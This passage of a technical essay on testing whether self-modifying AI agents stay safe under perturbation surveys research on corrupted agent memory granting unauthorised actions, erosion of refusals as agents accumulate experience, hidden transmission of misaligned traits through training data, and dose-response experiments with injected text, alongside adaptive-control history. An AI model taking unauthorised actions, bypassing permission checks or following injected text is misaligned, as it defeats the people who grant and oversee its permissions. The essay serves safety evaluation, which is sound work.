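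Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, wrote fictional workplace histories in which managers grant, narrow and withdraw permissions. One model condensed each history into a memory, and another acted on the memory without seeing the history. When the memory wrongly showed an action as permitted, the acting model took it in 99.0 percent of trials. When the researchers corrected only the memory, the model took the action in 1 of 390 trials. Using a different acting model hardly changed the results, so the error depended on the memory rather than on which model acted on it.

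The same experiments show why testing should continue after a repair. In a small procurement test, rebuilding the memory from the full history after the last misleading message left unauthorised actions at 2.5 percent. When two ordinary updates followed the rebuild, the rate was 48.1 percent. Logs can also reintroduce a source the tester believes is gone. When the researchers fed the acting model's own log back into memory, the memory-writing models created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 in a control with neutral messages. Legitimate work fell 14.3 percentage points below the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

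Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term "misevolution" for unintended harmful change in agents that modify themselves. One of their coding agents refused 99.4 percent of harmful requests before it accumulated memories and 54.4 percent afterwards. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9 percent. In a separate test, agents either created a tool for one task and used it unsafely in another, or reused a vulnerable tool, in an average of 65.5 percent of cases.

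A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the content of the memories did the damage or just the longer prompt. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a control to separate the two. They let agents accumulate experience from benign tasks only, with the weights unchanged. On a benchmark of harmful browser tasks, the success rate of harmful requests to GPT-4o rose from 37 to 51 percent with the memories, but only to 38 percent when extra instructions of the same length replaced them. The memories mostly described how to get things done, which made the agents readier to act when they should have refused. Harmful requests succeeded more often with all seven models tested, and the rate did not return to its initial level for any of them as the updates continued.

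A stability claim should therefore count ordinary experience as a disturbance, even if every saved item looks harmless. New entries in memory can also push out old ones. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lose abilities this way, and a safety rule in the same memory could presumably disappear too.

### Weights, and traits hidden in training data

A tester can disturb the weights directly, with random noise or a chosen change, or indirectly through fine-tuning. Neither method leaves a page or note to delete, so removing the source means ending the flawed training, and the persistence test then continues with ordinary training. Shao and colleagues tried a stronger remedy, additional safety training, on a model that had trained on tasks it generated itself. The model's rate of safe responses rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the level before self-training.

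The number of flawed examples doesn't fully measure the size of a perturbation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) fine-tuned four models on mathematics, code or medical answers that contained errors. Subtle errors often made the models about as dishonest in unrelated situations as severe errors did, and sometimes more so.

Training data can carry a trait that is invisible in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on the numbers also came to favour owls. Misaligned behaviour passed to students in the same way. The mechanism remains unclear, according to Nature Asia's summary, and the preferences tested were simple.

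Screening the content does not reliably stop the transfer. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained students on a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it rose even when the text expressed dislike of that animal. Testers may also look for the wrong trait, because a different trait can transfer more strongly than the teacher's own (*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, 2026).

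*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives serious reason to think the effect is too fragile to matter much. The paper studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. For one Qwen model, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent when the addition was the size that worked best. With the model's usual system prompt removed, the figure was only 12.9 percent. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

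*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) then followed a trait through ten generations, also with LoRA. Only the starting teachers trained on text about owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on its predecessor's numbers. All of the teachers' answers mentioned owls, compared with 55.6 percent in generation one and 21.1 percent in generation ten. The untreated base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Between generations one and ten, the rate fell on average by about 10 percent of its previous value each generation. The researchers had selected two of the three starting teachers because unusually many of their outputs passed the numbers-only filter, so other lineages may lose the trait faster.

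Without the usual system prompt, generation ten never mentioned owls, which agrees with Nief and colleagues. But on every test prompt, the model's internal activations were still displaced from the base model's in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. Adding a generation-ten student's displacement to the untreated base model made that model mention owls, even without the system prompt. A trait's failure to appear when the prompt changes is therefore weak evidence that the trait has gone. A persistence test on a successor model should use both the training prompts and new ones and, where possible, measure internal activations.

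### Retraining on a model's own output

Model collapse is a broader decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on generated data. Papers from 2023 and 2024 established that models can lose rare cases and variety over successive generations. By 2026 researchers had turned to asking under what conditions this happens. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) names the quality of the first model, the share of real data and how the training set grows.

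Suppose that in each generation a share $\alpha$ of the training data is fresh and real, and the rest comes from the previous model. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the model's output distribution and the real one. Mixing in the real data multiplies this distance by $1-\alpha$. If imperfect training then adds an error of at most $d$,

$$e_{t+1} \le (1-\alpha)\,e_t + d, \qquad \text{so in the long run } e_t \text{ is at most about } \frac{d}{\alpha}.$$

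This is the one-number recursion with $a = 1-\alpha$. Without real data, $a = 1$ and errors can accumulate in every generation. With 1 percent real data the deviation can reach at most $100d$, with 10 percent $10d$, and with 90 percent about $1.1d$. A small share of real data can keep the deviation bounded but still let it grow too large for the model to be useful. The calculation assumes that $d$ does not grow as the model gets worse.

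More detailed work fits this pattern. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for normally distributed data when each generation's output entirely replaces the real data, and argues that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the qualitative picture. After $T$ generations without real data, the expected distance from the real distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

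$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{T^2\, d_{\mathrm{eff}}}{128\pi\, n_{\min}}\right),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective dimension of the data and $n_{\min}$ the smallest sample size. With a dimension of 100 and samples of 10,000, this minimum is 0.0025 after 10 generations, 0.22 after 100 and 0.63 after 200. A ten-generation test could easily miss a collapse that is mathematically certain.

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a type of model common in image generation and finds that the output remained stable when 90 percent of each generation's data was fresh. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same mixing scheme and finds that truncation error alone can move the model progressively away from the real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes another remedy, in which a developer keeps the earlier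 real data and adds to it. This often works much better than replacing the data, although *Screening Collapse* notes that avoiding collapse still requires some technical conditions.

Developers who collect data from the web may not know $\alpha$, because the data includes other models' output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses models that train on one another's output. It defines collapse as a much larger error than the same amount of natural data would have produced, which suggests using a second model trained on an equal amount of real data as a control. Passing that comparison supports a claim about overall quality, but separate tests are needed to show that the model has kept its safety properties and has not acquired a hidden trait.

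### The evaluator and the update procedure

A disturbed evaluator affects the system through the versions it accepts. Gong and colleagues give an example with two proposed updates, which lead to harmful actions at rates of 10 and 30 percent. Choosing between them at random gives an average of 20 percent. An evaluator that always picks the second, perhaps because that update finishes more tasks, adds 10 percentage points of risk through selection alone. To measure this shift, developers have to keep the rejected proposals and test them too.

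*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a disturbance of this kind. Simulated users rated conversations with an assistant, which then trained on those they preferred. Assistants trained on biased users' preferences became more dishonest than those trained on normal users' preferences. The gap was larger when assistants simply imitated the preferred conversations than when they trained with KTO, which learns from approval and disapproval. The bias had entered the weights, so correcting the users would not by itself remove it. A persistence test would continue training the biased assistant on normal feedback. For the coding agent, the equivalent is to restore a judge that checks permissions and see whether the agent discards the workaround over the next few updates.

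Cerruti and colleagues in effect disturbed an update procedure by changing how models wrote memory. With structured records, unauthorised actions averaged 0.8 percent when a model wrote the memory once from the full history and 27.7 percent when it revised its previous memory after each new batch of messages. The researchers then made a small, sensible edit to the procedure by adding an instruction to record only permissions that an authorised person had granted. Unauthorised actions fell from 45.9 to 11.8 percent in finance but rose from 10.5 to 20.4 percent in cybersecurity, where the instruction caused more failed attempts to save legitimate changes.

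Restoring the old update procedure does not undo the updates that the changed one accepted. If the coding agent had stopped running security checks on new skills for ten rounds, the tester would need to restore the checks and then examine the skills saved during those rounds. Gong and colleagues add that tests designed for the original procedure may not cover the kinds of updates the new one proposes.

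### Claims tested at a single entry point

Cerruti and colleagues included only acting models that refused every unauthorised request and carried out every authorised one when their memory was correct. A developer who tested these models by varying only the requests could have reported a perfect score. But the models nearly always took the unauthorised action when their memory wrongly permitted it.

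Testing only the memory can show that an agent never uses an unsafe skill placed in its library, but it cannot show whether the agent would write such a skill itself. Conversely, an agent that reads about a workaround and saves nothing may still follow the same workaround when it finds it in a library inherited from another agent. A claim about the whole path from input to later versions therefore needs both a test that follows the effect of a changed input along that path and direct perturbations of each place where the system keeps changes.

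A developer can reduce this work by closing entry points. If the weights are frozen, the skill library is read-only and the agent cannot reach the evaluator, a test through the input covers much more of the system. Otherwise, the claim should specify the entry point tested and treat the others as unknown. If a tester showed the coding agent a misleading page and found no effect remaining after five updates, the tester could claim that this agent does not retain workarounds of that kind from web pages under its current rules for saving skills. If an update changed those rules, the tester would need to repeat the test.

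## How the size and duration of a disturbance change the verdict

A tester who shows the coding agent one misleading page and checks the agent again five updates later has chosen a size and a duration, and either choice can decide whether the agent passes. The best-documented evidence of this comes from adaptive control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers that retune themselves as they run. In the late 1970s, several research groups proved that these controllers were stable. By the early 1980s, the same algorithms had failed in simulations under small disturbances that the proofs left out.

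### The stability proofs of the late 1970s

An adaptive controller steers a system, which engineers call the plant, by multiplying measured signals by adjustable parameters. In the most common design, a reference model describes how the plant ought to respond to a command. The tracking error $e$ is the plant's output minus the model's. If $w$ is one of the measured signals and $\theta$ is the parameter that multiplies it, the update rule is

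$$\dot\theta = -\gamma\, e\, w.$$

The dot means rate of change, and the adaptation gain $\gamma$ sets how fast the controller learns. If the output is too high while $w$ is positive, the rule lowers $\theta$. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to a gradient rule from 1958, which could cause instability when the adjustment lagged too far behind the error. Later designers therefore derived their update rules from Lyapunov's stability theory.

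The argument is short in the simplest case. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the gap between the parameter and its ideal value, and suppose that the error obeys $\dot e = -\lambda e + \tilde\theta w + v$, where $\lambda$ is positive and $v$ is a disturbance. Then

$$V = e^2 + \frac{\tilde\theta^2}{\gamma} \quad\text{changes at the rate}\quad \dot V = -2\lambda e^2 + 2ev.$$

Without a disturbance, $V$ cannot increase, so neither the error nor the parameter can grow without bound. A disturbance can make $V$ grow whenever the error is smaller than $|v|/\lambda$, because the second term can then outweigh the first. The parameter is therefore no longer guaranteed to stay bounded when the error is small, which is when the controller appears to be working well.

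The proofs also assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of accumulation between a change in the control signal and its effect on the output. Knowing this, the designer could build a loop whose relevant response lagged by at most 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle, at every frequency. Real plants also have unmodelled dynamics, which are fast behaviours that designers leave out of their models, such as those of a bending structure or a slow actuator. These add lag at high frequencies.

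Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein presented their objection to these proofs at a conference in 1982. The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), argued that every physical design faces both unmodelled dynamics and unknown disturbances, such as electrical hum. The theorems were correct, but their assumptions did not hold for the machines engineers wanted to control.

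### Slow drift under a small disturbance

The failure comes from the multiplication in the update rule. Suppose that a disturbance $A\sin\omega t$ reaches the measured output. It then appears in the signal $w$ and also in the error $e$, because the controller calculates the error from the same measurement. Their product contains $A^2\sin^2\omega t$, which is never negative and averages $A^2/2$. The update rule adds up this product over time, so with $\gamma = 1$ the parameter moves steadily in one direction at a rate of about $A^2/2$. If the loop becomes unstable once the parameter has moved a distance $K$, the time to failure is

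$$T \approx \frac{2K}{A^2}.$$

With $K = 1$, a disturbance of amplitude 0.5 causes failure after 8 time units, and one of amplitude 0.05 causes failure after 800. A tester who applied the smaller disturbance for 50 time units would see the parameter move about 6 percent of the way to the limit and only a faint ripple in the output. The controller would pass, although it is unstable under that disturbance.

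A disturbance cannot make a fixed linear controller unstable, and halving the disturbance halves its effect on the output, so a tester can learn a good deal from a brief test at small amplitude. In an adaptive system, the tester has to make the run four times as long each time the amplitude halves.

More generally, if the oscillations in the error and the signal have amplitudes $a$ and $c$ and a phase difference $\varphi$, the drift rate is $\tfrac12 ac\cos\varphi$, which is zero only if the two are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the relevant amplitude is that of the disturbance remaining at the output after the controller has acted. A loop that suppresses a disturbance well therefore drifts slowly, which makes the eventual failure harder to find.

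Under this relation, testers could raise the amplitude tenfold and run the test for a hundredth of the time, but only if the same mechanism operates at both amplitudes. A large disturbance may push an actuator to its limit or trigger a safety monitor that a small one would never trigger, and the short test would then measure a different mechanism.

### The simulated failures

The plant in the main simulations was

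$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u,$$

where $u$ is the control signal, $y$ is the output and $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The first factor is the plant as the designer knows it. The second is a fast, heavily damped part missing from the designer's model. For slowly changing signals it is almost exactly 1, so slow tests would hardly detect it. The controller adjusted two parameters, $k_y$ for the output and $k_r$ for the command, starting from $-0.65$ and $1.14$.

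| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result | Length of plotted run (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable | 20 |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | no instability observed | 20 |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable | 72 |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | unstable after slow drift | 560 |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | unstable after slow drift | 1,120 |
| 2.0 | $0.1\sin 8t$, less damped plant | unstable after slow drift | 560 |

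In the first two runs, the larger oscillation was the harmless one because of the lag around the loop. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, gives this lag as 133 degrees at 8 radians per second and 180 degrees at 16.1. At 180 degrees a correction arrives with its sign reversed, so the adaptation enlarges the error it should reduce. The adaptation's effect at that frequency also grows with time, and once the signal comes back around the loop larger than it started, the output grows out of control. This happened while both parameters were still well inside the range in which a fixed controller would have been stable, so inspecting them would have given no warning.

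The third and fourth runs differ only in the frequency of the disturbance. At 16.1 radians per second, the loop amplifies the disturbance more as $k_y$ grows in magnitude, which speeds up the drift. At 8 radians per second, the loop eventually suppresses the disturbance, which slows the drift. A rough calculation that assumes the drift is slow gives failure times of about 80 seconds at the higher frequency and 590 seconds at the lower, close to the lengths of the plotted runs.

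The constant disturbance is even more deceptive. With $\kappa = -k_y$, the loop reduces a constant disturbance of 3 to $3/(1+2\kappa)$, so the parameter obeys approximately

$$\dot\kappa = \frac{9}{(1+2\kappa)^2}.$$

The parameter starts at 0.65, and the loop without adaptation becomes unstable at about 17. The drift slows from 1.7 per second to 0.007 near that limit, which the parameter reaches after about 800 seconds. The rise from 10 to 17 takes nearly four fifths of that time. A tester who plotted the parameter for only the first few minutes would see it slow down and could easily conclude that it was settling.

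The last run in the table used a disturbance one fifth as large as in the fourth, but failure took about the same time. Under the inverse-square relation, failure on the same plant should have taken 25 times as long. The times were similar because Rohrs and colleagues replaced the unmodelled part with a less damped one, $100/(s^2+8s+100)$. If the rest of the plant is unchanged, the limit on $\kappa$ falls from about 17 to 4.4. The run shows that a small disturbance can cause failure, but it provides little evidence of how failure time depends on amplitude.

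The second run also deserves caution because twenty seconds without instability is weak evidence when the system's other failures took several minutes. The 1985 paper says only that the algorithm "may stabilize" at that frequency. Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic had already found errors in earlier simulations, as the 1983 version acknowledges.

### Replies and repairs

Rohrs and colleagues concluded in 1983 that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. Two years later they softened this conclusion, accepting the algorithms where a stable backup controller or another safety net was available. They also reported that filtering high frequencies out of the output or the error did not work as a remedy. Filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which the input caused instability.

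In a commentary published after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant command carries only enough information to determine one parameter, and this controller was adjusting two. In the plant above, the average output matches the reference model whenever $k_r = 0.5 - k_y$. The starting values lie almost on this line, and the pair $k_y = -10$, $k_r = 10.5$ lies exactly on it. The average tracking error is the same all along the line, so even a tiny disturbance can push the parameters along it until the unmodelled dynamics make the loop unstable.

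On this account, the remedy is a command signal that varies enough to identify both parameters. A sinusoid does this if its frequency is low enough to avoid the unmodelled dynamics and its amplitude is large enough to outweigh the disturbance. Engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it keeps supplying the information needed to identify every parameter. For cases where the command might not be persistently exciting, Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it falls too low, either adding test signals or switching off the adaptation.

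Rohrs and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They objected that a well-excited system may tolerate only extremely small disturbances, and that the inputs that destabilised their simulations count as exciting by the usual measure. Later theory supports both sides. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, a 1986 result guarantees bounded behaviour if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. It also shows that, for some systems and disturbances, a command without enough excitation lets the parameter drift without limit. The verdict depends on the size of the disturbance relative to the excitation in the command, so a test report that gives only the disturbance is incomplete.

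Other researchers changed the update rule. The simplest change adds a leak, which pulls the parameter gently back towards zero:

$$\dot\theta = -\gamma\,(e\,w + \sigma\theta).$$

With the leak, the parameter stops drifting under the sinusoidal disturbance at a distance of about $A^2/(2\sigma)$. For $\sigma = 0.01$, that is 12.5 at an amplitude of 0.5 and 0.125 at an amplitude of 0.05. If the limit $K$ is still 1, the leak delays failure under the larger disturbance only from 8 to 8.3 time units, but the smaller disturbance never causes failure, however long it lasts. The threshold amplitude is $A = \sqrt{2\sigma K}$, or about 0.14, whereas without the leak every disturbance eventually caused failure. Adding the leak has the same effect as lowering $a$ from 1 to just below 1 in the one-number recursion.

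The threshold has a drawback, because the leak pulls the parameter toward zero even when its ideal value is far from zero. Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues describe this trade-off in *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, where a larger $\sigma$ makes the controller more robust but worse at tracking. A dead zone, which makes the controller ignore errors below a set size, prevents drift from small disturbances but also prevents learning from small errors that matter.

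A third repair, projection, keeps the parameter inside a fixed range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that a controller with projection keeps all its signals bounded for any bounded command and any starting point within the range. The proof covers a first-order plant combined with a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. In the Rohrs example, the loop is stable while the feedback parameter stays below about 17.03 in magnitude, and the paper sets the projection bound at 16.7.

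They then repeated both sinusoidal commands with a controller that adjusts only one parameter. At 8 radians per second, the parameter never came near the bound. At 16.1 radians per second, it reached the bound after 1,377.5 seconds and then stayed within the range. When they removed the bound, the system became unstable. A ten-minute test would have ended long before the parameter reached the bound, so it could not have shown whether the repair worked.

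The theorem still has demanding conditions. Choosing 16.7 requires knowing that the limit is 17.03, which depends on the frequency and damping of the dynamics that the designer supposedly could not model. On the less damped plant, where the limit is about 4.4, the same bound would let the parameter drift into the unstable range. The theorem also does not cover the kind of external disturbance that caused the slow drift. It guarantees only boundedness, and with a constant command of 10, the simulated system settled into an endless cycle in which the parameter left the edge of its range and returned.

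Some adaptive systems repeatedly fail and then recover. A disturbance can slowly move the parameters of a quiet system to the edge of instability. The output then oscillates violently, which supplies the excitation the controller needed to learn better parameters. The output calms down, and the drift starts again. Engineers call this cycle bursting. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that it can occur whenever a system learns and controls at the same time without enough excitation. A tester who looks only between two bursts sees a well-behaved system, so the test has to last longer than the interval between bursts, which the tester does not know in advance.

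### Margins for a controller that keeps learning

A system's margin is the largest perturbation of a given kind that it can take without losing the claimed property. Engineers commonly use two margins for fixed controllers. The gain margin is how many times stronger the feedback can get before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop tolerates. In a fixed linear system, both depend only on the loop and not on the size of the command or the history of the run, so a single measurement holds until someone changes the controller. Certification rules for aircraft rely on measurements staying valid in this way.

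In an adaptive system, the strength of the feedback changes as the controller learns from the commands and disturbances it receives. Nguyen and colleagues write that, strictly speaking, such a system cannot have a phase margin in the global sense. Engineers can still measure one after freezing the parameters or letting them settle, but the result applies only to those parameter values.

Many researchers use the time-delay margin instead. The tester inserts a delay between the controller and the plant and lengthens it until the system is on the verge of instability. This works while the controller is learning, and needs no assumption that the system is linear. For a fixed controller with feedback strength $g$ on the one-number plant $\dot x = ax + u$, with $g > |a|$, the exact margin is

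$$\tau^* = \frac{\cos^{-1}(a/g)}{\sqrt{g^2-a^2}}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $g = 2$, the system tolerates a delay of 0.60 seconds. At $g = 10$ it tolerates only 0.15 seconds, because a stronger controller does more harm when it acts on old information.

Calculating the margin is much harder for an adaptive controller, and methods disagree widely even in the simple case. For $g = 2$, one standard approximation gives 0.67 seconds, which is unsafe because it is above the true value, and one method based on Lyapunov functions gives 0.17. For adaptive systems, an earlier method gave estimates at least a thousand times smaller than the simulated margins. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the adaptive controller by a linear one over short windows of time. The simulated margins were about 20 to 30 percent larger than their average estimates, so the estimates were safe and still close enough to be useful.

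In one example, the system tolerates a delay of 0.59 seconds with the controller frozen, but only about 0.41 seconds when the controller adapts. A developer who switched off adaptation for the test would have certified a delay of half a second, which makes the adapting system unstable.

The margin also shrinks as the adaptation gain rises, so a controller that learns faster tolerates less delay. In Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, the margin depends on the product of the gain and the mean square of the plant's state. Doubling the size of the commands therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the gain, and a margin measured during gentle manoeuvres overstates the margin during violent ones. They propose adjusting the gain in each time window to hold the margin at a chosen value, and accept somewhat poorer performance in return. But their estimate for each window uses data already collected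 in that window, so it describes what has already happened.

### Evidence from flight

Adaptive controllers have also failed on real aircraft. On 15 November 1967, NASA's third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The accident destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only aerospace accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

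Analysts differ about how much the adaptive controller contributed to the X-15-3 accident. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) focuses on how the controller's interaction with the aircraft's dynamics might have led to instability. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) gives more weight to flaws in the interface design and to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that affected the pilot's decisions. These accounts are compatible, since an electrical fault can set off a bad interaction between a controller and an aircraft. But several disturbances occurred at once, so this accident alone cannot show which of them the system would have survived in isolation.

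NASA's later flights with the NF-15B, a modified fighter, came much closer to a perturbation test. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights in which a neural network adjusted the control commands. Engineers simulated a failure by freezing the left stabilator, a tail surface that helps control both pitch and roll. They froze it either at the position it needed for steady flight or 2 or 4 degrees away. Two pilots then tried to hold formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Without a failure, both gave a rating of 2 for fine tracking.

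| Offset of frozen surface | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, with adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, with adaptation (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| −2 degrees | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| −4 degrees | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Adaptation generally improved the pitch response. In one case it cut the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands by about 30 percent, and Pilot A described the aircraft as less sluggish. However, Pilot B experienced a rolling oscillation at 0 and −2 degrees but not at −4, the largest failure. An engineer who tested only the largest failure, expecting it to cover the milder ones, would have missed the oscillation.

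The offset mainly changed the initial jolt. Once the aircraft had retrimmed itself, its response to small commands with adaptation off was practically the same in all three cases. But the network had learned different weights. In the two bad cases, one weight fed roll commands strongly into the pitch axis, which reduced an unwanted coupling but distorted the roll response. At −4 degrees, a second weight compensated for this. According to the engineers' model, a larger second weight would also have restored a normal roll response at −2 degrees.

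A dead zone kept the network from finding this value. The network's designers had set the threshold for adaptation at 120 percent of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, so that the network would not keep adapting to trivial errors. In formation flight, the roll errors never exceeded this threshold, even while the aircraft was oscillating, so the dead zone also prevented the network from responding to a small but serious error. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest a smaller dead zone, but note that this would make the system more sensitive.

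The comparison rests on only two pilots and a handful of flights. Pilot A's rating of the same failure without adaptation improved from 5 to 3 between two test dates, so some of the difference between adaptation on and off may come from the pilots' practice.

L1 adaptive control, a later family of designs, puts a filter between fast adaptation and the control signal so that rapid learning does not excite the aircraft's fast dynamics. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that designs combining a filter with high gain have had significant successes. Flights in which engineers deliberately inject unmodelled dynamics are the most useful for estimating such a controller's margin, because the engineers can increase the added lag in steps until handling deteriorates. The NF-15B results show that freezing a tail surface cannot provide such a scale.

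### How far the analogy holds for learned systems

Neural networks that learn by gradient descent use the same basic operation as an adaptive controller, multiplying an error by a signal and adding up the results. They also have far more parameters than most streams of tasks can pin down, so Åström's explanation carries over well. If a model keeps training on a narrow range of tasks, its parameters can move a long way in directions that those tasks do not measure, and its scores may not change until the tasks do. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a related case, in which a neural network controls a plant well after extensive training and the plant then changes unexpectedly. They consider such a system highly prone to bursting, and in 2021 they listed guarantees for it as an open problem.

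The inverse-square relation carries over less reliably, because it depends on the same disturbance entering both factors of the product. If the noise in the error is independent of the noise in the signal, and each has a standard deviation of $A$, their product averages zero and the parameter wanders at random. After $t$ rounds it has typically moved about $A^2\sqrt{t}$, so it takes roughly $K^2/A^4$ rounds to reach the limit. With $K = 1$, that is 16 rounds for $A = 0.5$ and 160,000 for $A = 0.05$. A test with independent noise can therefore badly underestimate the risk from a small shared disturbance.

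For the coding agent, a shared disturbance would be a fault that affects both the agent's actions and the test suite's scoring of them. Suppose the build server wrongly reports some permission checks as passed. The agent bypasses the permission because of the false report, and the test suite uses the same report and approves the action. Each case changes the instruction file in the same direction. If separate faults affected the agent and the test suite, many of the errors would cancel. A tester can compare the two arrangements by introducing the same number of false reports in each and measuring how much the instruction file changes.

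The analogy is weakest in its units. An engineer can halve the amplitude of a sinusoid without changing anything else, but halving the number of words in a misleading page, like the injections that Kaplanski measured in tokens, may make it more persuasive. No one has an equation for the coding agent from which to calculate $K$, either. Developers can still vary the size and duration of a perturbation separately and look for a threshold, but they have to find the relation between the two by experiment, and repeat the experiment when an update changes how the agent learns.

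## Separating the effect of a perturbation from ordinary randomness

Unlike a simulated controller, a loop built on a language model does not repeat itself exactly, which makes it harder to measure the relation between dose and effect by experiment. Because of random sampling, two copies that began with the same text may be writing about different things after a few dozen steps. If a tester inserts a false sentence into one copy and the two then end differently, the sentence may not have caused the difference.

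### Three runs from one starting text

The solution is to run the loop three times from the same starting text. Runs A and B receive no perturbation, and run Z receives one at a chosen step. The tester decides in advance what counts as the same end state, then calculates three rates over many starting texts:

- **Raw switching** is the share of starts from which Z and A end differently.
- The **stochastic floor** is the share from which A and B end differently.
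- **Net switching** is raw switching minus the floor.

In Kaplanski's main experiment, raw switching reached 67 percent at the largest dose, over a floor of about 35 percent. Out of 100 starting texts, the perturbed run ended differently from its control in 67 cases, but about 35 would have differed anyway, which leaves an effect of about 32 points. Nobody can tell which of the 67 runs the injection changed. The floor also limits net switching to about 65 points, so the injection produced about half the largest effect this measure could register.

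All three runs need the same starting text because different texts lead to different endings, which would otherwise count as an effect. The floor also has to come from the same experiment. In Kaplanski's pilots, off-topic text switched only 18 to 26 percent of the loops that append their output, below the 35 percent floor from the later, larger experiment. The pilots and the later experiment probably grouped end states differently, since off-topic text is unlikely to make a loop more repeatable. Kaplanski lists a switching rate of zero for the pilots' controls, presumably because each control was compared with itself, so this zero is not a floor.

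Net switching can also miss a real effect. For one starting text, let $p_k$ be the probability that an unperturbed run ends in state $k$, and $q_k$ the same probability for a perturbed run. Then

$$\text{raw} = 1-\sum_k p_k q_k, \qquad \text{floor} = 1-\sum_k p_k^2, \qquad \text{net} = \sum_k p_k\,(p_k-q_k).$$

Suppose that 80 percent of unperturbed runs end in state 1 and the rest in state 2, and that the perturbation sends every run to state 1. Two unperturbed runs then end in different states 32 percent of the time (the floor), and a perturbed run differs from an unperturbed one 20 percent of the time (raw switching). Net switching, which is raw switching minus the floor, is minus 12 points, even though the perturbation changed the outcome of every run that would have ended in state 2. A tester should therefore also report how often each end state occurs with and without the perturbation.

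None of these rates shows whether the perturbation itself moved the run and kept it there. **Persistent escape** requires the run to change state at the injection and still be displaced at the last step. The looser version, lasting departure, accepts any final state other than the original, while the stricter version accepts only the new state the run first jumped to.

### Half of the runs switch at about 40 tokens

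Kaplanski measured all of these in a set of 37 experiments. In the main one, Kaplanski instructed gpt-4o-mini to continue a text naturally. Each output, of up to 120 tokens, was added to a transcript that kept only its latest 12,000 characters. At step 15 of 30, injected text replaced the model's output. The injected text came from late in another run that had started from a different kind of text, so it read like a plausible continuation. To identify end states, Kaplanski ran the last 4,000 characters of each transcript through an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. An algorithm then sorted these lists into 12 clusters. Each dose had 200 runs, four from each of 50 starting texts, which were divided evenly into five families.

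| Injection (tokens) | Raw switching | Net switching | Persistent escape, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

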